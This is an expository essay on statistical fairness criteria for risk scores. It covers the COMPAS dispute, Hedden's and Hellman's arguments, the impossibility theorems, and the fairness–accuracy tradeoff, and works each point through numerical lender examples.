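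Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had ignored the difference in base rates and had inflated the false positive rate by pooling medium with high scores. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered the second objection by counting only high scores as flags. The false positive rates were then 16% and 5%, a ratio of three instead of two. ProPublica called this a starker disparity, although the gap had fallen from 21 to 11 percentage points.

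ProPublica's answer on base rates contains a mistake. It concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black one, because the likelihood ratio, which shows how much a flag raises the odds of reoffending, was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. But white defendants started from lower odds, 0.65 compared with 1.06. Multiplying each group's starting odds by its likelihood ratio gives 1.45 for white defendants, a probability of 59%, and 1.70 for Black defendants, a probability of 63%. ProPublica's own table has the same percentages, which show that Black defendants with a higher score were more likely to reoffend.

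ProPublica's sample also contained too many reoffenders because of a data error. Among people with less than two years of records, it kept those who had reoffended and dropped those who had not. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the overall reoffending rate at 36.2% after a correction, down from 45.1%. The correction changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

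Both sides were therefore describing real features of the same tool. ProPublica focused on defendants whom the tool had wrongly classed as future criminals, while Northpointe measured how often a flag is right, which is what a judge would want to know. The unequal false positive rates don't show that COMPAS held Black defendants to a stricter standard, because a group with a larger share of high-risk members will usually have a higher false positive rate under the same standard. Nor do the similar predictive values show that the score used the best information available, or that arrests track crime equally well in both groups.

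ProPublica's data also show that a high COMPAS score was a weaker sign of reoffending for women than for men. Among people rated high risk, 61.2% of the men and 47.5% of the women reoffended within two years. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Passing a test while treating people badly

Each family has cases in which a decision-maker satisfies the criterion and still does something objectionable.

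*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2012) describes how a decision-maker can satisfy equal selection while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Suppose the lender approves 700 people in each group. In B it approves the 700 with a score of 0.2, and 140 of them default. In A it holds a lottery, and 392 default, compared with 320 if it had used the scores. The lender has satisfied independence exactly, but it has also produced a record of bad loans that it can later cite as a reason to avoid group A. Comparing error rates would expose the lottery, because the lender turns away 30% of creditworthy people in A and 10% in B.

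With these scores, the lender can equalize both error rates only by deciding some cases at random. For example, it could flag a random 79% of the high scorers in A, and all the high scorers plus a random 13% of the low scorers in B. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of about 22% and a false negative rate of about 32%. But about 93 low scorers in B would lose loans that they would have been certain to get with the same score in A, and about 74 of them would have repaid.

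*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) makes the best-known case against relying on calibration. It describes a bank that deliberately ignores income and credit history and scores people only by neighborhood. As a numerical example, suppose that 60% of applicants in the east of a city default and 30% in the west, whichever group they belong to. Of the 1,000 applicants in each group, 800 from group A and 200 from group B live in the east. The bank gives everyone in the east a score of 0.6 and everyone in the west 0.3, and refuses scores above 0.5. These scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups. Yet the bank turns away 320 of the 460 creditworthy people in A (70%) and 80 of the 640 in B (13%). It could have approved many of them if it had looked at their credit histories.

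An even cruder score would also be calibrated within groups. The original lender could give everyone in A a score of 0.56 and everyone in B a score of 0.38, based only on their group. With a threshold of 0.5, it would refuse everyone in A. Calibration only requires a score to match the average risk of the people who share it, so the lender doesn't have to find out anything else about them.

Calibration within groups also takes little effort to achieve. In *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt proved that in many settings a model trained only to predict well will be close to calibrated within groups, and will violate separation and independence more strongly as its predictions approach the best possible. A vendor who reports calibration by race may only have trained the model competently.

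### Hedden's coins

These cases show that satisfying a criterion isn't enough for fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden lists eleven criteria, including all the main ones above, and argues that ten of them aren't necessary for fairness either.

The argument uses a game in which everybody gets a coin at random, and each coin has a label that correctly states its chance of landing heads. Each person then goes to room A or room B at random. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The prediction rule uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

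1. If fairness requires some criterion, every perfectly fair algorithm satisfies it. One perfectly fair algorithm that violates the criterion is enough to show that fairness does not require it.
2. The coin rule is perfectly fair to people in both rooms. It uses the one fact that matters and ignores the room, and no other rule can be expected to predict better. The label isn't a proxy for the room either, since chance decided who went where.
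3. The coin rule can violate ten of the eleven criteria at the same time, even when the rooms have equal base rates.

Fairness therefore requires none of the ten criteria. To support the third premise, Hedden puts 20 people in each room. Room A has 12 coins labeled 0.75 and 8 labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 labeled 0.6 and 10 labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads at the rates on their labels, 10 people in each room get heads.

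| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |

The rule makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are harder to predict. Calibration within groups is the only listed criterion the rule is guaranteed to satisfy, since a label of 0.6 means a 60% chance in any room.

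The fact that calibration survives one example doesn't prove that fairness requires it, but Hedden offers a separate reason to think so. If the same score indicates different risks for different groups, using it seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. Hedden still says only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary and doubts that it is sufficient, so the neighborhood lender is not a counterexample to this view. Fairness might also require a model to ignore group membership, which could conflict with calibration. If the coins had no labels, and people knew only that room A's coins land heads 10% of the time and room B's 30%, the only calibrated score would be based on the room. Hedden would then give up the rule against using group membership.

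The conclusion is about predictions and does not settle whether decisions based on them are fair. Hedden compares a fair algorithm with harmful effects to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers most. A city can keep the charge and cut taxes for people on low incomes. Similarly, a court could keep an accurate score and change the threshold for detention, or a government could address the conditions that raise one group's risk.

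### Replies to the argument

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues accept that the argument is valid but deny that it tells us much about machine learning. Summarizing their paper in *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) explains that one can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times. Nobody can do this with a borrower, so a lender predicts what one person will do from what other people did. Criteria that are unnecessary for predictions like those about coins might still be necessary for predictions about people.

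Hedden partly anticipated this. He repeats the argument with real people and real features, such as those used to predict default, and assigns the people to rooms at random. The rule still treats no one unfairly because of their room. But this version assumes that each person with a score of $x$ has a probability $x$ of defaulting, while a real lender knows only that people with that score default at a rate of $x$ on average. Hertweck's reply therefore has some force, but it doesn't show that equal error rates are required, and Hertweck says only that the question remains open.

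One could also question whether a false positive in the coin game is a mistake about anybody. Before the toss there is no fact about who will get heads, so a person with a 0.6 coin that lands tails has no complaint. A patient tested for a disease, however, already has it or doesn't. A healthy patient who tests positive has been misjudged, and may reasonably ask why this happens more often to people like them. Equal error rates might therefore matter more for diagnosis than for forecasts of crime or default, which would weaken the objection to COMPAS that its error rates are unequal.

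Other critics doubt that even calibration is necessary for fairness. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that we don't regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. It is also unclear which groups should count, since everybody belongs to many, and COMPAS was much less well calibrated by sex than by race. Requiring calibration for every possible group is hopeless, because one such group is the people who will go on to default, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for them.

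A more constructive response is to consider a weaker criterion called base rate tracking, which requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, show that every score calibrated within groups satisfies this criterion, but not every score that satisfies it is calibrated. The coin rule must therefore satisfy it too. If Hedden's list had included base rate tracking, calibration would not have been the only criterion to survive.

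### Hellman's defense of error rates

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defended a version of ProPublica's measure in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a year before Hedden's article. Hellman argues that the two sides of the COMPAS dispute were answering different questions. Equal predictive value is relevant to what we should believe about a person with a given score, but fairness is mostly about what we do, and that depends on how harmful a mistake would be. In one of Hellman's examples, a doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby after somebody finds a bat in the house. The doctor thinks the baby is very unlikely to have rabies, but recommends the shots because untreated rabies is fatal.

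Hellman also argues that unequal predictive value isn't necessarily unfair to anyone. Suppose an exam measures women's knowledge more reliably than men's. We can't tell whether it treats men unfairly until we know whether its errors tend to raise or lower their grades.

Hellman's preferred measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. A society that would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person has decided how to weigh the two errors, and it should weigh them the same way for everybody. In ProPublica's data, the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as if somebody had decided that wrongly flagging a Black defendant matters less than missing a dangerous one, and the opposite for white defendants.

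Hellman concedes that this appearance is misleading, because the ratio depends on who is in each group as well as on how the tool weighs errors. An unequal ratio is therefore a reason to suspect unfairness and to look for its source. The data may be wrong, as when police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct. Or the data may be right but reflect an earlier injustice. If Black defendants left school early because their schools were bad, and the tool counts leaving school early as a risk factor, a court that relies on the tool uses that earlier injustice as a reason to wrong them again.

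Hedden's argument does not refute this position, and Hedden acknowledges that Hellman treats an unequal ratio as evidence of unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. Hedden also accepts that violating one of the ten criteria can be some evidence of unfairness. They still disagree about how strong that evidence is, which depends on the groups. In the coin game, an investigator would find nothing wrong, because people were assigned to the rooms at random. With Black and white defendants in the United States, Hellman thinks there is good reason to expect both bad data and past injustice.

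## Why the fairness criteria conflict

While the COMPAS dispute was still going on, two teams independently proved, using only school algebra, that a tool cannot have equal error rates for two groups and also flag both equally reliably, except in special cases. The dispute would have been easier to settle if Northpointe could have given COMPAS both properties.

### Four rates that constrain one another

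Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considered yes-or-no flags. Among the people a lender flags, a share PPV (the positive predictive value) will default and a share 1 − PPV will not. The ratio of false to true positives is therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV. The same people can also be counted by outcome. In a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$, there are $\text{FPR}\,(1-p)N$ false positives and $(1-\text{FNR})\,pN$ true positives, where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Setting the two ratios equal and rearranging gives

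$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

Both loan groups fit:

| | $p/(1-p)$ | $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ | $1-\text{FNR}$ | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1.273 | 0.25 | 0.857 | 0.273 |
| Group B | 0.613 | 0.25 | 0.632 | 0.097 |

The first factor is the base rate expressed as odds, which the lender can't change by adjusting its model. The second factor is the same for both groups if flags are equally reliable in both. A's false positive rate would then have to be 2.08 times B's, even if their false negative rates were equal. The actual ratio is 2.8 because the lender also flags a larger share of the defaulters in A. With the base rates in ProPublica's data, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 1.6.

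There is one way to avoid the conflict without perfect prediction. If the lender flagged half the defaulters in each group and nobody else, every flag would be right, and both groups would have a false positive rate of 0% and a false negative rate of 50%. But approved applicants in A would still be more likely to default than those in B (39% versus 23%).

### The theorem for scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It considers three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for defaulters in both groups, and the same average score for repayers in both groups. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

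To see why, suppose that defaulters average $y$ and repayers average $x$ in both groups. The average score in a group with base rate $p$ is then $(1-p)x + py$. Calibration makes that average equal to $p$, because people who score 0.8 default 80% of the time, and so on for every other score. Subtracting the equation for B from the equation for A leaves

$$(p_A-p_B)(y-x) = p_A-p_B.$$

If the base rates differ, dividing by their difference gives $y-x=1$. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every defaulter must score 1 and every repayer 0.

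The proof uses only the gap between the groups' average scores, so it doesn't require an assumption as strong as calibration. The same argument works for base rate tracking, the weaker criterion that Stewart, Eva and colleagues studied, and proves their impossibility theorem.

Neither exception helps much in practice. Perfect prediction requires data that determine each person's outcome, which lenders and courts don't have. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions but doesn't distinguish between people. More informative scores may still fail to meet them. In Hedden's coin game, both rooms had a base rate of 50% and correctly labeled coins, yet people who got heads had an average score of 0.69 in room A and 0.52 in room B.

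The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a judge's private estimates, so replacing an algorithm with a person doesn't avoid the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if all three conditions nearly hold, then either the prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

### Keeping calibration and equalizing one error

A lender that insists on calibration can still equalize one of the two averages. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows how, but if nobody can improve the predictions for the group with the worse average, the lender has to make them worse for the other group.

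The average score of applicants who repay is 0.36 in group A and 0.26 in group B. To raise B's average to 0.36, the lender would choose 87% of B's applicants at random, ignore their files and give each of them a score of 0.38, B's base rate. The scores would remain calibrated. But the average score of defaulters in B would fall from 0.58 to 0.41, and the gap between the defaulters' averages in A and B would grow from 0.14 to 0.31.

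Equalizing the average scores of creditworthy people would make their chances of refusal much less equal. With the threshold at 0.5, everyone whose file the lender ignored would get a loan, so the false positive rate in B would fall to 1.3%, while in A it would stay at 27.3%.

Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other calibrated method could equalize the average with fewer errors. When they tried the method on real data, equalizing one error between men and women in predictions of income widened the gap in the other error. In predictions of heart disease, they equalized a weighted sum of the two errors between middle-aged and older people, which took little change because the sums were already close. The method failed with COMPAS because Black defendants who were not rearrested had such high average scores that white defendants couldn't match them even if the tool ignored every white defendant's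 file.

### Every pair of families conflicts

Smola and Smola gave short proofs that any two of the three families conflict when base rates differ.

| Pair | Scores that can satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Independence and sufficiency | None |
| Independence and separation | Only scores unrelated to the outcome |
| Separation and sufficiency | Only perfect scores |

Independence and sufficiency conflict most directly. A calibrated score must average 0.56 in A and 0.38 in B, but independence requires the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so the same average. Relabeling the scores does not remove the conflict, because under sufficiency the lender could convert them back into default rates.

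For independence and separation, write TPR for the share of defaulters whom the lender flags. The share of a group that it flags is $\text{FPR} + p\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$. Under separation both rates are the same in A and B, so the gap in selection is

$$(p_A-p_B)(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}).$$

The gap in refusal rates disappears only if the lender flags defaulters and repayers equally often, which it could do by lottery. When the lender in the previous section randomized some decisions to equalize its error rates, it flagged about 68% of defaulters and 22% of repayers in each group. Its refusal rate would still have been about 8 percentage points higher for A than for B.

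This conflict also undermines attempts to repair the data before building a model. Researchers have tried to transform people's features to remove all trace of group membership, hoping that every model built on the new features would be fair. For that to work, the features would have to satisfy both independence and separation. By the same argument, they would then contain no information about the outcome. Existing methods therefore remove only part of the group information.

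### How much unfairness has to go somewhere

These theorems rule out perfect fairness without showing how far from it a score must be. Elzayn and Goldin derived an equation for the total. It covers any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, even if it isn't calibrated within each group. Let $d_1$ be the average score of defaulters in A minus that of defaulters in B, and let $d_0$ be the same gap among repayers. Let $c(s)$ be the default rate of people in A who score $s$, minus the rate in B at the same score. Then

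$$w_1d_1+w_0d_0+\sum_s w(s)\,c(s)=\text{Brier score}\times\big[P(A\mid Y=1)-P(A\mid Y=0)\big].$$

The first two terms measure score imbalance, and the sum measures miscalibration. The quantity in brackets is A's share of defaulters minus its share of repayers. Each weight is the product of three numbers: the fraction of the population in the relevant category (defaulters, repayers or people who score $s$), A's share of that category, and B's share of it.

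For the lender, the calculation is:

| | Defaulters | Repayers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 940 | 1,060 |
| A's share | 0.5957 | 0.4151 |
| Average score, A | 0.714 | 0.364 |
| Average score, B | 0.579 | 0.258 |
| Gap | 0.135 | 0.106 |
| Weight | 0.1132 | 0.1287 |
| Weight × gap | 0.0153 | 0.0136 |

The right side is $0.16 \times 0.1807 = 0.0289$, which equals $0.0153 + 0.0136$. Miscalibration contributes nothing because the score is calibrated in both groups.

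The proof splits one covariance twice. Let $G$ be 1 for people in A and 0 for people in B. The covariance between group and default is 0.045. Overall calibration means that this equals the miscalibration term plus the covariance between group and score. The covariance between group and score is in turn the imbalance term plus a part that arises because defaulters score higher and A has more of them. For the lender, that last part is 0.0161, and subtracting it from 0.045 leaves 0.0289. In symbols, with $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the average scores of all defaulters and all repayers, and $\Delta$ for the bracket on the right of the identity, what remains is

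$$\text{Var}(Y)\,\Delta\,\big(1-(m_1-m_0)\big).$$

Overall calibration also makes $1-(m_1-m_0)$ equal to the Brier score divided by $\text{Var}(Y)$, which gives the identity. The identity implies the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues that if every gap is zero, either the Brier score is zero or the base rates are equal.

The lottery that equalizes error rates shows how unfairness can move from imbalance to miscalibration. We can treat its flags as a score with two values, 0.74 for flagged people and 0.27 for everyone else, the overall default rates in those two sets. The imbalance is now zero. But 80% of flagged people in A default, compared with 66% in B. Among people who aren't flagged, the rates are 34% in A and 20% in B. The Brier score rises to 0.195, so the total rises from 0.029 to 0.035, all of which is now miscalibration.

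Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS, a census income dataset, German credit records and a Portuguese bank's marketing data. They trained four kinds of model with more and more features, corrected each one to be calibrated overall, and found that the measured total closely followed the predicted one. Since the identity holds by algebra, this mainly confirms that it can be estimated well from ordinary samples.

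A second experiment was more informative because its result did not follow from the algebra. It used methods from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. The methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and to lower accuracy, which raised the total. A further test added a penalty for unequal average scores among people who had the outcome. On some datasets, the penalty also narrowed the gap among people who did not have the outcome, but on COMPAS it reversed that gap.

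### Are accuracy and fairness complements?

Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are "best viewed as complements", because a more accurate score has a smaller total when the gaps between groups A and B are added up. This is true of the total, but some gaps are positive and others negative, so a gap that favors A can cancel one that favors B.

Suppose the lender obtains much better data about B and can now predict perfectly who will default there, while its scores for A stay the same. The average Brier score falls by half, from 0.16 to 0.08, and the total falls by half with it. The gaps do the opposite:

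| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, both groups together | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gap among defaulters (A minus B) | 0.135 | −0.286 |
| Gap among repayers (A minus B) | 0.106 | 0.364 |
| Weighted total | 0.0289 | 0.0145 |

Both gaps have more than doubled in size. The lender still refuses 27.3% of creditworthy people in A but now refuses none in B. A regulator who looked only at the total would record this as a large improvement in fairness.

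In Hedden's coin game, people who got heads scored 0.17 higher on average in room A than in room B, and people who got tails scored 0.17 lower. These differences cancel to a total of zero because the base rates are equal.

The total also depends on how large each group is. If A had 100 members instead of 1,000, with the same proportions in every cell, each applicant would face the same odds, but the total would fall by about two-thirds, to 0.0099. The total is therefore a poor measure of how badly a small minority fares.

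Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge that positive and negative gaps can cancel in the sum, and that this need not be ethically acceptable. They suggest that a regulator who cares about the largest gap, or about the sum of the gaps' absolute values, should minimize that quantity subject to the identity. I read the identity as setting a minimum, because the absolute values of the weighted gaps must add up to at least the total. Better accuracy lowers this minimum, but a particular model's gaps can still add up to far more.

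### Why no finite checklist is enough

Smola and Smola proved in 2026 that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness as they define it, so a company can't get that guarantee by checking more criteria. They call this the Pokémon theorem, after the slogan "gotta catch 'em all".

Many criteria compare the average of some quantity in two groups. Equal selection, for instance, compares the average of a variable that is 1 for flagged people and 0 for everyone else. Suppose everybody in one group earns $40,000, while half of the other group earns $20,000 and half earns $60,000. The groups pass a test of equal average income but fail a test that compares the share earning less than $30,000. The theorem generalizes this example to any two groups whose data differ at all, showing that however many comparisons they pass, they fail some other one.

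The proof represents the whole difference between the groups' data as a vector $\delta$, in a space rich enough that $\delta$ is zero only if the groups' data have identical distributions. Each criterion is a direction $v_i$ in that space, and the groups pass if $\langle v_i,\delta\rangle=0$, meaning that the difference has no component in that direction. If they pass every test on the list, $\delta$ is perpendicular to all of the directions. But $\delta$ also has a direction of its own, and using it as the next criterion gives

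$$\left\langle \frac{\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert},\,\delta\right\rangle=\lVert\delta\rVert>0,$$

so the groups fail. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one applies even when base rates are equal.

In practice, a few criteria can capture most of the difference between two groups. Smola and Smola chose criteria that follow the main ways people vary in the pooled data, without looking at how the two groups differ. Two of these criteria were enough to reduce the squared difference between Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data to a tenth. The same reduction took 12 criteria for men and women in a census dataset on income, and 30 for white and non-white respondents in Californian census data. A single criterion built from the difference itself left no more than sampling noise. Simple data can also be checked completely. The lender's score has only two values, so comparing the share of each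 group that scores 0.8 is enough to determine whether the score satisfies independence.

The weak point in the argument is the step from "different" to "unfair". Under the theorem, any difference in the groups' features violates some criterion, whether or not the model uses those features. If applicants in A were two years older on average, a test of equal average age would fail, though no one would have been wronged. In the census data on men and women, the comparison that best detected the difference was most closely correlated with hours worked. That could reflect an injustice in who does unpaid work at home, but we can't tell from the theorem whether it does, or whether it would make a given decision unfair. Smola and Smola concede that whether a difference matters depends on the application.

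They have proved that a finite list generally cannot show that two groups are identical, but a fair lender doesn't need them to be. The result is still useful as a narrower practical warning that if a lender equalizes the groups' false positive rates at a threshold of 0.5, those rates may not stay equal if it later moves the threshold to 0.3.

### Accepting small gaps

The theorems forbid exact equality, which few regulators demand. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied the case where false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values may differ slightly between groups. They counted the combinations of rates that satisfy Chouldechova's equation on a grid of whole percentages. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with exact equality to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points,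 they found solutions when the groups' base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20.

They then used five real datasets, which gave 32 combinations of a prediction task and a characteristic such as sex or race. For each combination, they searched for a set of people whom a model could flag while keeping all three gaps small. They found one in 29 of the 32. Base rates near 50% made the search easier. For commuting times in New York, such a set existed even though the base rates of racial groups differed by as much as 21 points. For a Ukrainian exam in German, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students, there was none.

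These results show that a suitable set of people exists, but not that a model can find it. The search used the true outcomes, which a lender doesn't know in advance. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find such a model.

The hypothetical lender could in fact meet a 5-point tolerance using its existing scores. It would refuse a random 40% of the high scorers in A and a random 62% of those in B, and approve everyone else:

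| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 10.9% | 6.0% |
| False negative rate | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |

But the number of defaulters who get loans would rise from 220 to about 600, and the lender would treat people with the same score differently because of their group. A creditworthy person in A would still be 1.8 times as likely to be refused as one in B. When a lender flags few people, both false positive rates are low, so a tolerance in percentage points can allow a large ratio between them.

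Equal error rates are much easier to combine with equal accuracy than with equal predictive value. If both error rates are 20% in both groups, accuracy is 80% in each, even if the base rates differ. This example fits neither of the two exceptions that Bell and colleagues give for both accuracy and predictive value.

### Separating the score from the decision

Another approach applies different criteria at different stages. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, showed that calibrated scores can be compatible with equal error rates in the decisions based on them. In the lender's lottery, for example, each applicant keeps a calibrated score, and the lender equalizes the error rates only when it decides whom to refuse.

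This doesn't contradict either theorem. The average scores of defaulters still differ between A and B, as Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem requires, and the flags have unequal predictive values, as Chouldechova's equation requires. A loan officer can trust the score to mean the same thing in both groups, but the lender must use group membership when it makes the decision, which may be disparate treatment under US law.

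*Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method, FAIM, for compromising between incompatible fairness criteria. The user chooses how much weight to give each criterion, and FAIM adjusts the scores using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. The paper discusses using FAIM where legal obligations conflict. The method makes the compromise explicit, but someone still has to choose the weights and justify them to the people they disadvantage.

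### Outcomes with more than two values

The theorems above assume that the outcome either happens or doesn't. Elzayn and Goldin constructed an example in which the conflict disappears for an outcome on a continuous scale. Suppose the outcome is the fraction of a loan that a borrower repays, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lender knows only whether each borrower will repay more than half, and predicts 0.75 for those who will and 0.25 for the rest. Group A makes up 90% of the borrowers in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower half, and within each half, the fraction repaid doesn't depend on group.

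On average, members of group A repay 70% of their loans and members of group B repay 30%. The predictions are imperfect because all borrowers who repay between 51% and 100% get the same prediction. But the predictions are calibrated in both groups, and borrowers who repay the same fraction get the same prediction regardless of group.

The example avoids the conflict only because the lender predicts perfectly which half a borrower will fall into and the groups differ in no other respect. If the lender instead had to predict whether borrowers would repay more than three-quarters, the outcome would have two values again, the lender's information would no longer determine it, and the conflict would return.

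Elzayn and Goldin also found conditions that restore the impossibility for continuous outcomes. One is that A's share of borrowers either never falls or never rises as the fraction repaid increases. The other is that the average prediction never changes by more than the outcome does. The example breaks the second condition, because the prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 as repayment passes one half. Many ordinary models make predictions that stay closer to the average than the outcomes do, so a lender that switches from predicting default to predicting the amount repaid may well face the same conflict.

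## Whether fairness costs accuracy

The impossibility theorems set one fairness criterion against another. Many researchers also expect fairness to conflict with accuracy, so that a lender who adopts even one criterion will make more mistakes. Their argument is short. Of all the rules a lender could use to refuse loans, at least one is the most accurate. A fairness requirement takes some rules away. If it takes away every rule with the highest accuracy, the lender must settle for a worse one, and otherwise accuracy stays where it was. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all rules and $\mathcal{C}$ contains only those that meet the requirement, then

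$$\max_{r\in\mathcal{C}}\text{accuracy}(r)\;\le\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\text{accuracy}(r).$$

This is why Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, wrote that demanding more fairness "can never improve performance". As mathematics this is beyond dispute, but it applies to a real lender only under four assumptions:

1. The recorded outcomes are correct. If the records misstate who defaulted, the rule that fits them best may not be the most accurate one in fact.
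2. The lender already uses the best possible rule. A lender with a poor model may be able to replace it with one that is both fairer and more accurate.
3. The data are fixed. Better information about applicants can raise accuracy and narrow a gap at the same time.
4. Accuracy is the goal. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan has already given up some accuracy by choosing a threshold below 1/2.

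The argument also doesn't establish how much accuracy is lost, and it is consistent with no loss. Nor does it conflict with Elzayn and Goldin's view that accuracy and fairness are complements, because their identity compares scores of different quality, whereas the argument concerns a constraint on a lender whose data stay the same.

### What equal error rates cost the lender

The hypothetical lender meets all four assumptions if we suppose that it wants accuracy and can't get better data. The lottery equalizes the lender's error rates by approving some high scorers in A and refusing some low scorers in B, but it lowers overall accuracy from 80% to 73.5%. No other rule based on these scores can equalize both rates with fewer mistakes. The table shows the number of mistakes, rounded to whole people.

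| | Single threshold | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy people refused, A | 120 | 95 |
| Creditworthy people refused, B | 60 | 134 |
| Defaulters given loans, A | 80 | 179 |
| Defaulters given loans, B | 140 | 121 |
| All mistakes | 400 | 530 |

The lender bears part of the loss, because it makes 80 more bad loans. Much of the rest falls on creditworthy people in B, three of whom lose a loan for every creditworthy person in A who gains one. Group A benefits less than one would expect from the equal rates, because most of its 124 additional borrowers will default, and a default may leave them worse off than a refusal.

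The cost is this high because the lender has no borderline cases. Reversing the decision about someone who scores $s$ adds $|2s-1|$ expected mistakes. At a score of 0.8, for example, the lender is wrong 20% of the time if it refuses the loan and 80% of the time if it approves it, a difference of 0.6. The total cost of any constraint is therefore

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{changed}}|2s_i-1|,$$

where the sum runs over the people whose decision the constraint changes. Menon and Williamson derived a more general version of this formula. Equal error rates change about 217 decisions, at 0.6 mistakes each, which gives the 130 extra mistakes. If those 217 people had scored 0.52, changing the decisions about them would have added only about nine.

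### The frontier

A frontier is a curve that shows the best possible accuracy at each level of fairness. Menon and Williamson worked out its general shape. The best possible accuracy never rises as the fairness requirement gets stricter, because every rule that meets a strict requirement also meets a looser one. The curve starts flat because a requirement doesn't lower accuracy if the most accurate rule already meets it. The flat part is longer when the features that predict the outcome reveal little about the group. Beyond the flat part, under many common measures of fairness, each further step toward equality reduces accuracy by at least as much as the step before.

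The frontier for the lender's selection rates is a straight line. The single threshold leaves a gap of 30 percentage points, and each point removed from the gap lowers accuracy by 0.3 points. Equal selection rates therefore lower accuracy by 9 points, to 71%.

Equal selection would cost something even with perfect foresight. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a rule flags the same share of both groups, their error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. Suppose the lender flags a share $f$ of each group. If 56% of A will default, it must be wrong about at least $|0.56-f|$ of A, because it has flagged too many people or too few. Likewise, it must be wrong about at least $|0.38-f|$ of B. Hence

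$$\text{error}_A+\text{error}_B\;\ge\;|0.56-f|+|0.38-f|\;\ge\;0.18.$$

At least one group must then have an error rate of 9% or more, however good the data. The bound gives both groups equal weight regardless of size, so if one is a small minority, overall accuracy can stay high while that minority bears nearly all the errors. Requiring equal error rates imposes no such minimum error, because a perfect predictor meets the requirement.

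*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) describes the decision rules that lie on the frontier when a fairness measure compares one average per group, such as the selection rate or the false positive rate. All of them apply a cutoff to each person's probability of success, and the cutoff may differ between groups. If a rule skips some people in a group and selects others with lower probabilities, the decision-maker can usually swap two sets of people so that the group's average benefit stays the same and the decision-maker's profit rises. Repeating such swaps eventually leaves only a cutoff. The result holds whether engineers adjust the data, the training or the finished scores. In one of the paper's examples, a model without access to group membership still had different cutoffs for different groups, because other features revealed the group.

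A rule on the frontier is efficient but can still be objectionable. Under some fairness measures, the best rule for one group selects people *below* a cutoff. A lender that wants equal repayment rates in both groups may do best by choosing riskier applicants over safer ones in one group.

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the optimal fair rule for decisions with more than two options, using methods that don't require group membership at the time of the decision.

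*Rethinking Pareto Frontier* (Chai, Lu and Wang, 2026) gives a more optimistic estimate. Chai, Lu and Wang calculated frontiers for COMPAS, a census income dataset and a set of celebrity photographs. The frontier for equal selection fell noticeably as the requirement became stricter, but the one for equal error rates was almost flat. They concluded that requiring equal error rates doesn't inherently reduce accuracy.

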